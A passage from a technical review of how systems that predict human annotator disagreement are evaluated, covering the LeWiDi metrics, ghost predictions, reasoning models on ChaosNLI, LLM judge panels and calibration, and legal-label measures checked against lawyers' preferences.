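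Ignatev and colleagues make the same complaint about the paraphrase data, where four people rate each item on an 11-point scale. They say that measuring strict distance from so few votes may unfairly penalise a smoother and arguably more plausible prediction, and that models optimised for smoother distributions generally did poorly in the competition.

When Sorensen and Choi removed parts of Opt-ICL one at a time, the two measures mostly moved together. On irony, the variants ranked in nearly the same order on both. Showing only one earlier label per annotator raised the error from 0.289 to 0.305 and the distance from 0.422 to 0.448. Omitting the training on the competition's data raised them to 0.316 and 0.486. Information about age, gender and nationality made little difference on any dataset.

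The choice of examples in the prompt had a less consistent effect. Ignatev and colleagues compared examples similar to the new item with examples that reflected how often the annotator used each label. With Claude Haiku 3.5 on the paraphrase dataset, the second method reduced the distance from 1.58 to 1.47 but raised the individual error from 0.15 to 0.16. They saw this pattern on several datasets and suggest that such examples keep predicted ratings within the annotator's usual range without making them more accurate.

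Within the individual subtask, the best system can also change with the measure. *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2025) compares five ways of representing an annotator, such as an identifier, demographic details or past labels. On the sarcasm development data, a different method scored best on each of absolute distance, F1 and ROC-AUC (the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one). The differences were small, and on the sarcasm and irony test data none of the five clearly beat predicting the most frequent answer. The method that Sarumi and colleagues call consistently best on irony, based on the development data, had the worst distance and error of the five on the irony test set.

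### The organisers' view of the measures

Leonardelli and colleagues chose the new distances to replace cross-entropy, which the first two editions had used. They cite a 2024 assessment in which Rizzi and colleagues found that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties and that the Manhattan and Euclidean distances suit yes-or-no labels better. After the competition, Leonardelli and colleagues judged the Manhattan and Wasserstein distances intuitive and robust. They also concluded that the measures for predicting each annotator reflected annotators' behaviour better than standard metrics, and that the measures for rating scales credited near misses fairly.

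On datasets with four or five votes per item, the Manhattan distance can favour overconfident forecasts, while cross-entropy does not, so "robust" is too strong there. The organisers do acknowledge that Wasserstein scores from different datasets are not comparable, because the largest possible distance depends on the scale (5 for sarcasm and 10 for paraphrase). They also say that more thought is needed on how best to evaluate ratings and whether modelling individual annotators is useful at all.

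### Scores against people instead of the majority

The individual subtask builds on *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which found that toxicity classifiers scored lower when compared with individual annotators' opinions instead of one aggregated label. Plank cites this as evidence of a gap between test metrics and how well systems work in practice.

The size of such a fall depends on how much annotators disagree. Suppose 80% of annotators agree with the majority label on every comment, and a classifier matches that label on 90% of comments. It then matches 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of individual votes. The classifier has not become worse, and even one that always matched the majority label would match only 80% of individual votes.

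Some of the dissenting votes may be mistakes, and a classifier should not lose credit for failing to copy them. Gordon and colleagues therefore separate stable opinions from mistakes before scoring, hence the name "deconvolution". Without that step, careless labelling would lower the score along with real differences of opinion. The LeWiDi error rate has no such correction and counts every label as the annotator's opinion.

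An average over annotators can also hide large differences in how well a system predicts each one. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested several kinds of systems that predict individuals' ratings on a large collection of datasets. The systems generally did better on people who tended to agree with others. Having more labels from a person did not produce a statistically significant improvement. A system can therefore have a low average error and still predict poorly for the people whose dissent it is meant to capture. *PERSEVAL* (2025), a framework for evaluating such systems, reports scores by text, personal trait and user as well as overall.

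### Predictions that no annotator made

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, measure how often a model gives an answer that nobody chose, which an error rate does not separate from a popular minority answer. Their Ghost Prediction score is the share of items on which the model's label is not among the human labels:

GP = (number of items with ŷ not chosen by any annotator) / N

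If a model gives one label for everyone, a ghost prediction, meaning a label no annotator chose, is wrong about every annotator on that item. When predictions differ between people, a model can be wrong about everyone without making a ghost prediction. The model that predicted the opposite of all ten irony votes did this, since it used only labels that people had chosen.

Lai and colleagues applied the measure to small and medium-sized Qwen and Llama models on four datasets of offensive or violent content, each with a rating scale of four or five points. The rate depends heavily on how many people rated each item. A rating picked at random is a ghost prediction whenever nobody chose that point on the scale, so the expected rate for random guessing follows from the published figures on how much of the scale annotators used:

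| Dataset | Annotators per item | Average share of scale points chosen by someone | Ghost rate for random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes (hate speech) | 5.5 | 58% | 42% |
| CADE (unacceptability) | 5.7 | 51% | 49% |
| Disentangling (offensiveness) | 32.3 | 92% | 8% |
| MHS (violence) | 5.9 | 35% | 65% |

As expected from these figures, all four models had their lowest ghost rates on Disentangling. The same effect appears on the 62/25/13 item. If a model answers contradiction, the chance that none of five random annotators chose that label is 0.87⁵, or about 50%. With 32 annotators it is about 1%. Ghost rates can therefore be compared between models on the same dataset, but not between datasets with different numbers of annotators.

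Smaller models generally made more ghost predictions (answers that no person gave) than larger ones, except on Attitudes. Larger models were more confident in the ghost predictions they made. All the models tended to be less certain on texts that people disagreed about, but this link was weaker on the datasets with many ghost predictions. A model's uncertainty is therefore a poor way to detect some ghost predictions.

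Lai and colleagues also used the ghost predictions to ask which people a model most resembles. They compared the quartiles of a model's mismatch scores on those items with the quartiles for each annotator in Disentangling. For profiles built on the other three datasets, about 21% to 22% of men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa were in the quarter of annotators closest to the model, compared with 28% to 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. They attribute the pattern to a bias in the text all the models were trained on.

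The evidence for that explanation is weak. The figures barely change across 12 combinations of model and dataset, which could also mean that the comparison depends mostly on the annotators' own scores and hardly on the model. When the profiles came from Disentangling itself, the closest group differed from model to model, and the share of the young men from Sub-Saharan Africa in the closest quarter ranged from 13% for the smaller Llama model to 27% for the larger one.

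## Reasoning language models before and after they reason

The Qwen3-32B model that BoN Appetit used in the 2025 competition is a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning on problems with one right answer that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Many labelling tasks, however, have several defensible answers. A chain of thought might help a model consider several readings of a sentence, or it might make the model settle on one.

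### Seven models on ChaosNLI

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open reasoning models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. They turned each ChaosNLI item into a multiple-choice question and took the model's raw scores for the option letters at the first position of its answer, once before the model had written any reasoning and once after it had finished. Each cell gives the result before and after reasoning, and lower Jensen–Shannon scores are better.

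| Model | MNLI accuracy | SNLI accuracy | MNLI Jensen–Shannon score | SNLI Jensen–Shannon score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.688, 0.644 | 0.668, 0.778 | 0.093, 0.080 | 0.144, 0.119 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.666, 0.689 | 0.615, 0.750 | 0.082, 0.077 | 0.133, 0.123 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.734, 0.672 | 0.689, 0.764 | 0.080, 0.072 | 0.127, 0.115 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.614, 0.609 | 0.738, 0.775 | 0.088, 0.082 | 0.133, 0.122 |
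| GLM-Z1-32B | 0.670, 0.640 | 0.545, 0.756 | 0.082, 0.077 | 0.134, 0.120 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.705, 0.614 | 0.766, 0.777 | 0.077, 0.083 | 0.124, 0.127 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.437, 0.672 | 0.596, 0.772 | 0.095, 0.077 | 0.145, 0.119 |

On the MNLI part, five of the seven models matched the majority label less often after reasoning, but four of those five came closer to the distribution of human votes. Qwen3 lost 4.4 points of accuracy while its Jensen–Shannon score improved from 0.093 to 0.080. On the SNLI part, every model became more accurate, but Seed's Jensen–Shannon score got slightly worse, from 0.124 to 0.127. On αNLI, both measures improved for all seven models. Across the 21 comparisons, the Jensen–Shannon score improved in 19 and accuracy in 16, and one improved while the other worsened in five.

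### How raw scores became probabilities

These Jensen–Shannon scores are surprisingly low. The paper's appendix defines them as distances, with a square root, but its main text calls them divergences. They make sense only as divergences, because as distances they would put the models almost as close to the MNLI votes as the second group of 100 people, who scored 0.070, even though the models miss the majority label on about a third of the items. In the results of Nie and colleagues, a uniform guess had an average distance of 0.302 on the MNLI part and 0.383 on the SNLI part, which implies average divergences of at least 0.091 and 0.147. If both papers use natural logarithms, several of the seven models were barely better than a uniform guess before they reasoned.

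The conversion from scores to probabilities explains this. Instead of the softmax, Chen and colleagues divided each letter's raw score by the sum of the scores:

qₖ = zₖ / Σⱼ zⱼ

The raw scores are typically above 10, so the results are always fairly even. Suppose a model's scores for the 62/25/13 item change during reasoning from (20, 18, 16) to (25, 15, 12):

| | Divided by the sum | TVD | Softmax | TVD |
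|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.25 |
| After reasoning | 0.48, 0.29, 0.23 | 0.14 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.38 |

The same change in raw scores brings the model closer to the votes under one rule and moves it away under the other. The top label, and therefore the accuracy, is the same under both. Chen and colleagues chose division because the softmax can change the entropy of the original scores, but raw scores have no entropy until a rule turns them into probabilities. Division also has a flaw that the softmax lacks, because adding 10 to every score flattens the divided result but leaves the softmax unchanged. Chen and colleagues don't report the before-and-after comparison with the softmax, so their finding that reasoning brings models closer to the votes may depend on the rule.

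### Continuing from another model's reasoning

To separate the effect of the reasoning text from that of the model, Chen and colleagues gave each of the seven models the texts that all seven had written, and then asked for an answer. This gives 49 combinations for each part of ChaosNLI. They described the score of model i with text j as a sum:

yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall average, αᵢ the effect of the model, βⱼ the effect of the text, and εᵢⱼ whatever remains. The share of variance for the model or the text is its sum of squares divided by the total. The table gives the shares for the model, the text and the remainder, in that order:

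| Score | MNLI part (%) | SNLI part (%) | αNLI part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.1, 99.5, 0.4 | 0.2, 98.6, 1.2 | 0.1, 99.4, 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon score | 83.3, 8.7, 8.1 | 67.7, 22.2, 10.1 | 76.9, 15.2, 7.9 |

Models that read the same reasoning text had almost the same accuracy, whichever model had written it. Their Jensen–Shannon scores depended mostly on which model was reading. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning text determines the final choice, while the reading model's built-in tendencies determine how it spreads probability over the other labels.

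The result for accuracy may arise simply because the texts usually close with an explicit conclusion, such as "So final answer: 'A'." Chen and colleagues also cut each text into ten pieces and asked for an answer after each piece. On the MNLI part, the text's share of the variance in accuracy was 4% halfway through, 38% after eight pieces, 65% after nine and 99.5% at the end. A model that merely copied the conclusion would produce the same jump, regardless of the quality of the argument before it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the conclusion drives the jump, but they leave experiments that change the format of the reasoning to future work.

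The result for distance has a different weakness. A share of variance does not measure the size of the differences, and after their own reasoning the seven models' scores on the MNLI part range only from 0.072 to 0.083. With the division rule, part of that range may come from the size of each model's raw scores. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a softmax at a temperature of 10, the model's share fell from 83% to 77% and the text's rose from 9% to 13%. The model still accounts for most of the variance, but one model may have larger gaps between its raw scores than another, and fitting a separate temperature to each model would remove that difference. The experiment therefore does not show that reasoning cannot shape the spread of probability.

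It also uses only one reasoning text per model and item. A model that writes different texts on different attempts has an overall answer distribution that averages over them:

P(answer) = Σᵣ P(text r) · P(answer | text r)

If six of ten reasoning texts conclude with entailment and four with neutral, the model's answers split 60/40, even though the model is nearly certain of its answer after each text. The first-token scores measure only the probability of each answer after one text.

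A model's reasoning can contain information about human disagreement that its final answer leaves out. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), people rated how likely a conclusion was, and Gemini 3 wrote longer chains of thought on items where the ratings were more spread out (rank correlation 0.50). The correlation between the length of a model's reasoning and the time people took to respond was at most 0.25.

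### Training on checkable answers

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reported a less favourable result. It compared models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which were trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, with chat models built on the same base models and trained on human preferences. The chat models answered either directly or after being told to reason step by step. The comparison covered 60 settings, which included five model sizes, prompts with and without worked examples, and two ways of obtaining a distribution.

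All five datasets pose questions with two possible answers. One asks whether a post is hate speech, three ask whether a Reddit comment expresses a positive, negative or ambiguous emotion, and one asks which of two chatbot answers is more helpful. For each dataset, Ni and colleagues drew 1,000 random items and 200 disputed ones, on which at least two annotators dissented and the minority had between a third and a half of the votes. Their distance measure equals TVD.

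On the disputed items, the R1 models were closer to the votes than the chat models in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons, compared with 62% on the random items. Written reasoning helped the chat models in about 70% of comparisons on both sets. Forcing the R1 models to reason longer rarely made a significant difference. The table gives the average TVD on disputed items for prompts without worked examples. ModernBERT is a small classifier that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of human vote shares.

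| System | Helpfulness | Hate speech | Positive | Negative | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, direct answer | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.223 |
| Chat models, step by step | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.217 | 0.193 |
| R1 models | 0.240 | 0.222 | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
| ModernBERT | 0.094 | 0.246 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.138 |

The R1 models did worse on all five datasets than the chat models that reasoned step by step, but better on four of them than the chat models that answered directly. With worked examples in the prompt, the R1 models did worse on four of the five than the chat models that answered directly.

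A constant forecast of 50% would have beaten every language-model average in the table. On the disputed items, the share of yes votes is never more than one sixth from one half, so that forecast has a TVD of at most 0.167. Any system that predicts values near 50% therefore scores well on this subset. ModernBERT had the smallest distance on the disputed helpfulness items, at 0.094. But on the random helpfulness items, the correlation between its predicted variance and the variance of the human votes was 0.003, so its predictions did not distinguish the items people dispute from the rest. It probably predicted a nearly even split on all of them.

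Selecting items by their observed votes also overstates the disagreement. On an item where 80% of all annotators would say yes, five random annotators split three to two about a quarter of the time. A model that correctly predicted 80% would lose credit when that happens.

To explain the weakness of the R1 models, Ni and colleagues read 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of cases the reasoning models focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat models considered people's different backgrounds. Training on mathematics and code is a plausible cause, but 40 items cannot establish it.

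### Ways of reading a distribution from a language model

Ni and colleagues obtained distributions in two ways. They either asked the model what percentage of annotators would say yes, or asked it ten times for the most likely human label and counted the answers. The stated percentages were closer to the human votes than the counts were in 92.5% of 120 comparisons on random items and 98.3% on disputed ones. They predicted the majority label better in only 28.3% of comparisons.

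The wording of the question explains much of this. As in the Opt-ICL example, a model that correctly predicted a 60/40 split among people should still name the majority label every time, which gives a TVD of 0.4. The wording also changed how the models ranked. The R1 models predicted the majority label better than the chat models in 62.5% of comparisons with counted answers, but in 36% with stated percentages.

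| Method | Used by | What the numbers describe |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over the scores of the options | Lyu and colleagues | The model's preference for the next token |
| Scores of the options divided by their sum | Chen and colleagues | The same order of preference, made more even |
| Count of repeated answers | Ni and colleagues | How often the model's own answer changes |
| Stated percentage | Ni and colleagues | The model's estimate of how people will split |
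| Votes of several models | Kohli | How much the models differ from each other |

Only the stated percentage is an explicit forecast of human votes. Using any of the others as a forecast assumes that a model's own uncertainty, or the differences between models, resembles disagreement among people.

The two studies conflict partly because they used different reading methods, but more because they made different comparisons. Chen and colleagues compared each reasoning model with itself before it had reasoned. Ni and colleagues compared reasoning models with chat models, which Chen and colleagues did not test. The studies agree where they overlap, because written reasoning also brought the chat models closer to the votes. It is still uncertain whether training on checkable answers makes the spread worse. The reading method matters here because a more decisive answer improves a prediction that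 the division rule has made too even, but worsens a stated percentage on an item that people dispute. Neither paper applies both methods to the same models and items.

Good calibration does not show that a model can predict human disagreement either. Ni and colleagues cite research in which training on checkable answers improved the calibration of models' confidence in their own answers, but they treat calibration and predicting disagreement as separate abilities.

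### Nine models as a panel

Developers also use language models to judge other models' output, often several at a time, in the hope that their votes will vary as people's do. The average TVD of Kohli's nine-model panel on ChaosNLI rose from 0.19 on the clearest third of the MNLI items to 0.35 on the most disputed third. Some of this increase would also occur with nine people. Nine randomly chosen annotators would have an expected TVD of about 0.06 on an item with a 95/5 split and 0.17 on the 62/25/13 item. Kohli reports no such baseline, but each of the panel's distances is far above the corresponding figure, so the panel's small size explains only part of the gap.

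The main reason is that the models make the same mistakes. Kohli computes the number of independent votes that a panel of k models is worth from φ, the average correlation between two models' errors:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. By this formula, adding similarly correlated models would never raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. On the MNLI part, the panel's accuracy was 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member, Qwen3-32B. On the SNLI part, it was 77.7%, against 84.2% for its best member.

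Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would reach about 94% on the MNLI part. That is probably too high a standard, because the simulation behind it groups items by how much people disagreed but not by how plausible a particular minority label is. If 47 of 100 people chose the second most common label, several judges could choose it for the same good reason, and the calculation would count this as a shared error.

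Asking the nine models to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.391 to 0.456. The panel's effective number of votes fell to 1.94, and its accuracy fell to 69.2%. The drop in accuracy fits the results of Chen and colleagues, who found that most models lost accuracy on the same items after reasoning.

### Agreement with the majority where people disagree

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, as the simulations by Richie and colleagues showed, and this can make a weak judge look reliable. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, sorted items by how many of the human annotators had chosen the most common label. They took 20 labels per item from Claude 3 Sonnet and compared the most frequent one with the human majority. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for MNLI, where each item has five human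 labels:

| Items | Share of items | Agreement among people | Model's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer than four agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over all items, the model appears to match people slightly better than people match each other. This advantage comes entirely from items on which people disagreed. The two columns also measure different things, because the majority label of five people varies less than any one person's label.

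Elangovan and colleagues show with simulated data that even random labels can look good when their agreement with humans is compared with the agreement between humans. Suppose two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. Their agreement is 0%, but any third answer, even a coin toss, matches one of them, so its average agreement with them is 50%. The more such items a test set contains, the better random labels look in this comparison.

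Sorting the items exposes the model's errors, but the human score of 1.00 is not a fair target. It is 1.00 by definition, because the group contains only items on which those five people agreed. A sixth person would sometimes disagree, as the ChaosNLI pilot showed when 50 new people labelled SNLI items that had been unanimous. The model's own score is more useful. It matched the human label on 89% of the unanimous items, and its errors on the other 11% are the hardest to explain by human disagreement.

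Changing the human reference can also change which judge ranks first. SummEval has three expert ratings for each of 1,600 summaries. On the summaries whose relevance the experts disagreed about most, Mistral Large 2 had a higher rank correlation with the median rating than Claude 3 Sonnet did (0.42 vs. 0.36). When the reference was a single expert's ratings, Sonnet had the higher correlation (0.22 vs. 0.19).

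A median or majority label summarises subjective judgements poorly, so Elangovan and colleagues propose a binned Jensen–Shannon divergence. It groups items by their median or most common human label, then compares the pooled human ratings in each group with the judge's. On 38 comparisons between answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority preference on 61% and Sonnet on 50%, but Sonnet had the lower (better) binned divergence, 0.13 against 0.18. The sample is small, and GPT-4 gave only one judgement per item, while Sonnet gave 20.

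Pooling has the same weakness as calibration error. A judge that is too generous on one item and too harsh on another in the same group can get a perfect score. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can hide large errors on individual items, and they recommend also reporting agreement on the unanimous items.

### Emotion labels

Low distance can also come from cautious predictions. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people who could choose any of 28 emotions. They sampled each model's labels 40 times per comment, ten times at each of four temperatures, and used the label frequencies as its distribution. They compared the models with a RoBERTa classifier trained on the same dataset. Divergence here is Jensen–Shannon divergence in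 bits, and entropy correlation is rank-based.

| Model | Divergence | Entropy correlation | Divergence after the best correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 | 0.449 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the dataset | 0.299 | 0.471 | Not tested |

Qwen3-8B was much closer to the votes than the other three language models, but it was hardly better at recognising which comments people disagree about. Inoshita and colleagues attribute its low divergence to a conservative strategy of choosing "neutral" more often than people did, which avoided large errors. The pattern was the same on a second dataset, in which sentences were rated from 1 to 5 for pleasantness and two other qualities. Qwen3-8B had the smallest average error (0.41, against 0.51 for GPT-5.4-mini), but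 its pleasantness ratings correlated less with people's (0.49 against 0.67). Its ratings stayed near the middle of the scale and varied about half as much as people's.

RoBERTa's lead may be somewhat inflated, because the 2,000 comments come from the corpus it trained on. Even a perfect forecast would have a divergence well above zero here, since three to five votes spread over 28 labels give only a rough estimate of the human distribution.

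The corrections reduced the gap by 12% to 14% for three of the four models. Temperature scaling did little, lowering Llama's divergence from 0.584 to 0.572. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from the model's rate for each emotion to the human rate, worked best for the three models with strong biases but raised Qwen3-8B's divergence from 0.453 to 0.471.

### Aligning judges with human ratings

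Lyu and colleagues compared such corrections on 14 sets of human judgements, including summaries, chatbot answers and ChaosNLI. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the table gives its average Jensen–Shannon distance from the human ratings:

| Correction | Average distance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.476 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 |
| Adjusting the model's activations | 0.352 |

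Dirichlet calibration fits a weight for every pair of labels, so it can shift probability from one rating to another, which temperature scaling cannot do with its single parameter. On the factual consistency of summaries, temperature scaling reduced the distance from 0.772 to 0.622, and Dirichlet calibration reduced it to 0.209. Dirichlet calibration applies the same mapping to every summary, so most of the original error was probably a general bias toward certain ratings rather than misjudgement of particular summaries.

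The method that Lyu and colleagues propose estimates a separate correction for each item and adds it to the model's activations at one layer. It had the smallest distance on 13 of the 14 sets. It also improved agreement with the average human rating, raising the mean rank correlation from 0.449 to 0.579, so here the spread and the single score improved together. For ratings on a scale, they trained it with the ranked probability score:

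RPS(q, y) = Σₖ (Fₖ − [y ≤ k])²

Here Fₖ is the predicted probability of a rating of k or lower, and the bracket is 1 if the annotator's rating y is k or lower and 0 otherwise. The sum leaves out the top rating, where both terms are always 1. The Wasserstein distance is biased toward overconfident forecasts when items have few votes. Squaring the differences avoids this bias, so the score works with individual ratings.

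Other corrections target the overall mix of ratings. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, adjust a judge's scores so that their distribution matches that of human scores on a small set of rated items. If 30% of the judge's scores are 4 or lower and 30% of the human scores are 3 or lower, a 4 from the judge becomes a 3. In their tests, this method gave the closest match to the human distribution and the best overall rank among the corrections. Corrections in general also narrowed the gap in error between small and large judges. But a corrected judge can have the right overall mix of scores and still score most items wrong, as it would if it ranked them all backwards.

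All these methods need human ratings to fit the correction. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that linear rescaling of a judge's scores is unreliable with fewer than about 40 human-rated items, because the uncertainty interval for its benefit includes zero. Putting the same items in the judge's prompt as examples worked better. This may not hold for predicting disagreement. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, worked examples in the prompt made models worse on average at matching the votes, although they helped on hate speech.

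## Legal questions: which measure agrees with practising lawyers

The choice of measure can decide which model ranks first, so Kurniawan and colleagues looked for a way to choose between measures. They asked practising lawyers which of two forecasts they preferred, then checked which measure agreed with their preferences. This was the last step of a comparison of 14 training methods and six measures on six datasets, which *Computational Linguistics* published in March 2026.

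Two of the six measures, accuracy and macro F1, use the majority label. Macro F1 averages F1 over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The other four measures use the human label distribution: soft accuracy, soft macro F1, entropy correlation, and the Jensen–Shannon score, which is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

### Two scores for the same forecast

Soft accuracy, the overlap between the human and predicted shares, comes from remote sensing. A patch of a satellite image can show both land and water, so researchers in that field give it a degree of membership in each class. Kurniawan and colleagues treat the share of annotators who chose a label in the same way:

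soft accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ min(pᵢₖ, qᵢₖ)

The measure adds up, over the labels, the smaller of the human share pₖ and the predicted share qₖ. This sum equals 1 − TVD because min(p, q) = ½(p + q − |p − q|) and each set of shares adds up to 1, which gives 1 − ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|. When the annotators all agree and the model is certain, the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

Some earlier work multiplied the two shares instead of taking the smaller one. Under that rule, a perfect forecast of the 62/25/13 item scores 0.464, while a forecast of 100% entailment scores 0.62. Kurniawan and colleagues rejected such alternatives because a perfect forecast should get the highest score.

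Their proof that soft accuracy never exceeds the Jensen–Shannon score uses a 1991 inequality, but a direct argument is short. For each label, let m = ½(p + q) be the average of the two shares and s = p / (p + q) the human part of their sum. Then, in base 2:

soft accuracy = Σₖ mₖ · 2 min(sₖ, 1 − sₖ)

1 − JS = Σₖ mₖ · h(sₖ), where h(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

Both functions of s are 0 at s = 0 and s = 1 and reach 1 at s = ½. Between these points, the first follows straight lines and h curves above it. Every label therefore adds at least as much to the Jensen–Shannon score as to soft accuracy.

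The gap between the two scores can be large. If 100 people split evenly between two labels and a model predicts 20/80, its soft accuracy is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70, but its Jensen–Shannon score is 0.93. A prediction of 35/65 halves the error, raising soft accuracy to 0.85 and the Jensen–Shannon score to 0.98.

The Jensen–Shannon score does separate some forecasts that have the same soft accuracy. If the votes are 70/30/0 and the model predicts 70/0/30, it gives no probability to a label that 30 people chose. Soft accuracy is again 0.70, and this time so is the Jensen–Shannon score. At a TVD of 0.3, the Jensen–Shannon score can lie anywhere from 0.70 to 0.93, depending on whether the model gives a chosen label no probability or only gets its share wrong.

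In the simulation with random pairs of distributions, the two scores were strongly correlated (0.92 to 0.98), but ordinary accuracy was only weakly related to soft accuracy in seven of the eight settings.

### Training on votes against training on majority labels

The six datasets cover hate speech, offensive tweets, misogyny in Arabic, NLI (the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI), moral sentiment and legal problems. Kurniawan and colleagues trained a model with about 100 million parameters on each dataset, and also trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on the English ones. With the two parts of ChaosNLI counted separately, there are 13 combinations of dataset and model, and 78 settings with six measures each.

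The two simplest ways of using the votes did best overall. One trains on the vote shares, and the other (repeated labelling) makes each annotator's vote a separate training example. Each clearly beat majority-label training in 68 of the 78 settings, though not in the same 68. The exceptions fall mostly on the two measures that use the majority label:

| Training target | Better than majority labels on accuracy and macro F1 | Better than majority labels on the other four measures |
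|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | 18 of 26 settings | 50 of 52 settings |
| Individual votes | 19 of 26 settings | 49 of 52 settings |

Training on the votes almost always improved the fit to the human label distribution, and it improved prediction of the top label in about 70% of settings. The settings where accuracy or macro F1 did not improve all involved Llama or the small Arabic dataset, which has about three annotators per item.

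Repeated labelling did better than vote shares with Llama on ChaosNLI and hate speech. This is surprising, because the two methods have the same average gradient. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that a large model benefits from seeing one vote at a time, which leaves it more freedom in how it spreads probability. Giving the vote-share method as many training steps did not improve it, so longer training does not explain the difference. However, repeated labelling takes much more computation, since it makes the training data 100 times larger on ChaosNLI.

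Kurniawan and colleagues also trained models directly on the Jensen–Shannon score and on the soft versions of accuracy and F1. Training on votes did as well or better in 23 of 26 settings, even when models were evaluated on the score that the other method had optimised. One model trained on soft accuracy for hate speech predicted a share of zero for every test item. They attribute this to the imbalance between the labels. TVD probably contributes too, because it rewards predicting the median vote share, which is often zero for a rare label.

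### The lawyers' comparisons

The legal dataset contains about 11,000 descriptions of problems that people sent to Justice Connect, an Australian organisation that gives free legal help. On average, 5.5 lawyers read each text and chose one or more of 33 labels, such as "Neighbourhood disputes". Their agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.454. Kurniawan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the lawyers' specialisations and years of experience, and regard all the choices as valid.

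Since a text can have several labels, its shares need not add up to 1. Soft accuracy then becomes soft micro F1:

soft micro F1 = 2 Σᵢₖ min(pᵢₖ, qᵢₖ) / Σᵢₖ (pᵢₖ + qᵢₖ)

The Jensen–Shannon score instead treats each of the 33 areas as a separate yes-or-no question and averages the results. Most areas are irrelevant to any one text, so a model can score nearly 1 just by leaving them out. Suppose 80% of lawyers choose one area, 40% choose another, and nobody chooses the remaining 31. A model that predicts no area at all gets a Jensen–Shannon score of 0.974 and a soft micro F1 of zero. The real models' Jensen–Shannon scores were also bunched near the maximum of 1. After training on majority labels, RoBERTa scored 0.985 and Llama 0.983, while their soft micro F1 scores were 0.645 and 0.648.

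Eighteen lawyers judged forecasts for 445 texts. Each lawyer first read a text and chose the relevant areas, to form an opinion before seeing any forecast. The lawyer then saw two forecasts by models trained with different methods, listing only areas with a predicted probability above 0.1, and chose the more accurate one or said that both or neither were accurate. One of the 14 methods works only when each item has a single label, so it was left out, leaving 13 methods, or 78 pairs. Each pair received about eight judgements for each of the two models, or about 1,200 comparisons in total.

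An algorithm called rank centrality turned the judgements into a score for each method. It imagines a walker who moves from one method to another with a probability equal to how often the second beat the first. A method's score is the share of time the walker spends there, so beating strong methods counts for more than beating weak ones. Kurniawan and colleagues then computed the correlation between these scores and each measure, with p-values from a permutation test:

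| Measure | RoBERTa: correlation (p-value) | Llama 3 8B: correlation (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 | 0.787 (0.001) | 0.002 (0.984) |
| Macro F1 | 0.774 (0.005) | 0.087 (0.776) |
| Soft micro F1 | 0.804 (0.001) | 0.343 (0.249) |
| Soft macro F1 | 0.753 (0.006) | 0.213 (0.488) |
| Jensen–Shannon score | 0.674 (0.005) | 0.539 (0.070) |
| Entropy correlation | 0.339 (0.281) | 0.125 (0.689) |

The paper concludes that soft micro F1 and the Jensen–Shannon score are the best measures, and recommends reporting both. If only one can be reported, or the readers are not specialists, it favours soft micro F1 because that measure is easier to interpret.

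### How much the lawyers' answers can settle

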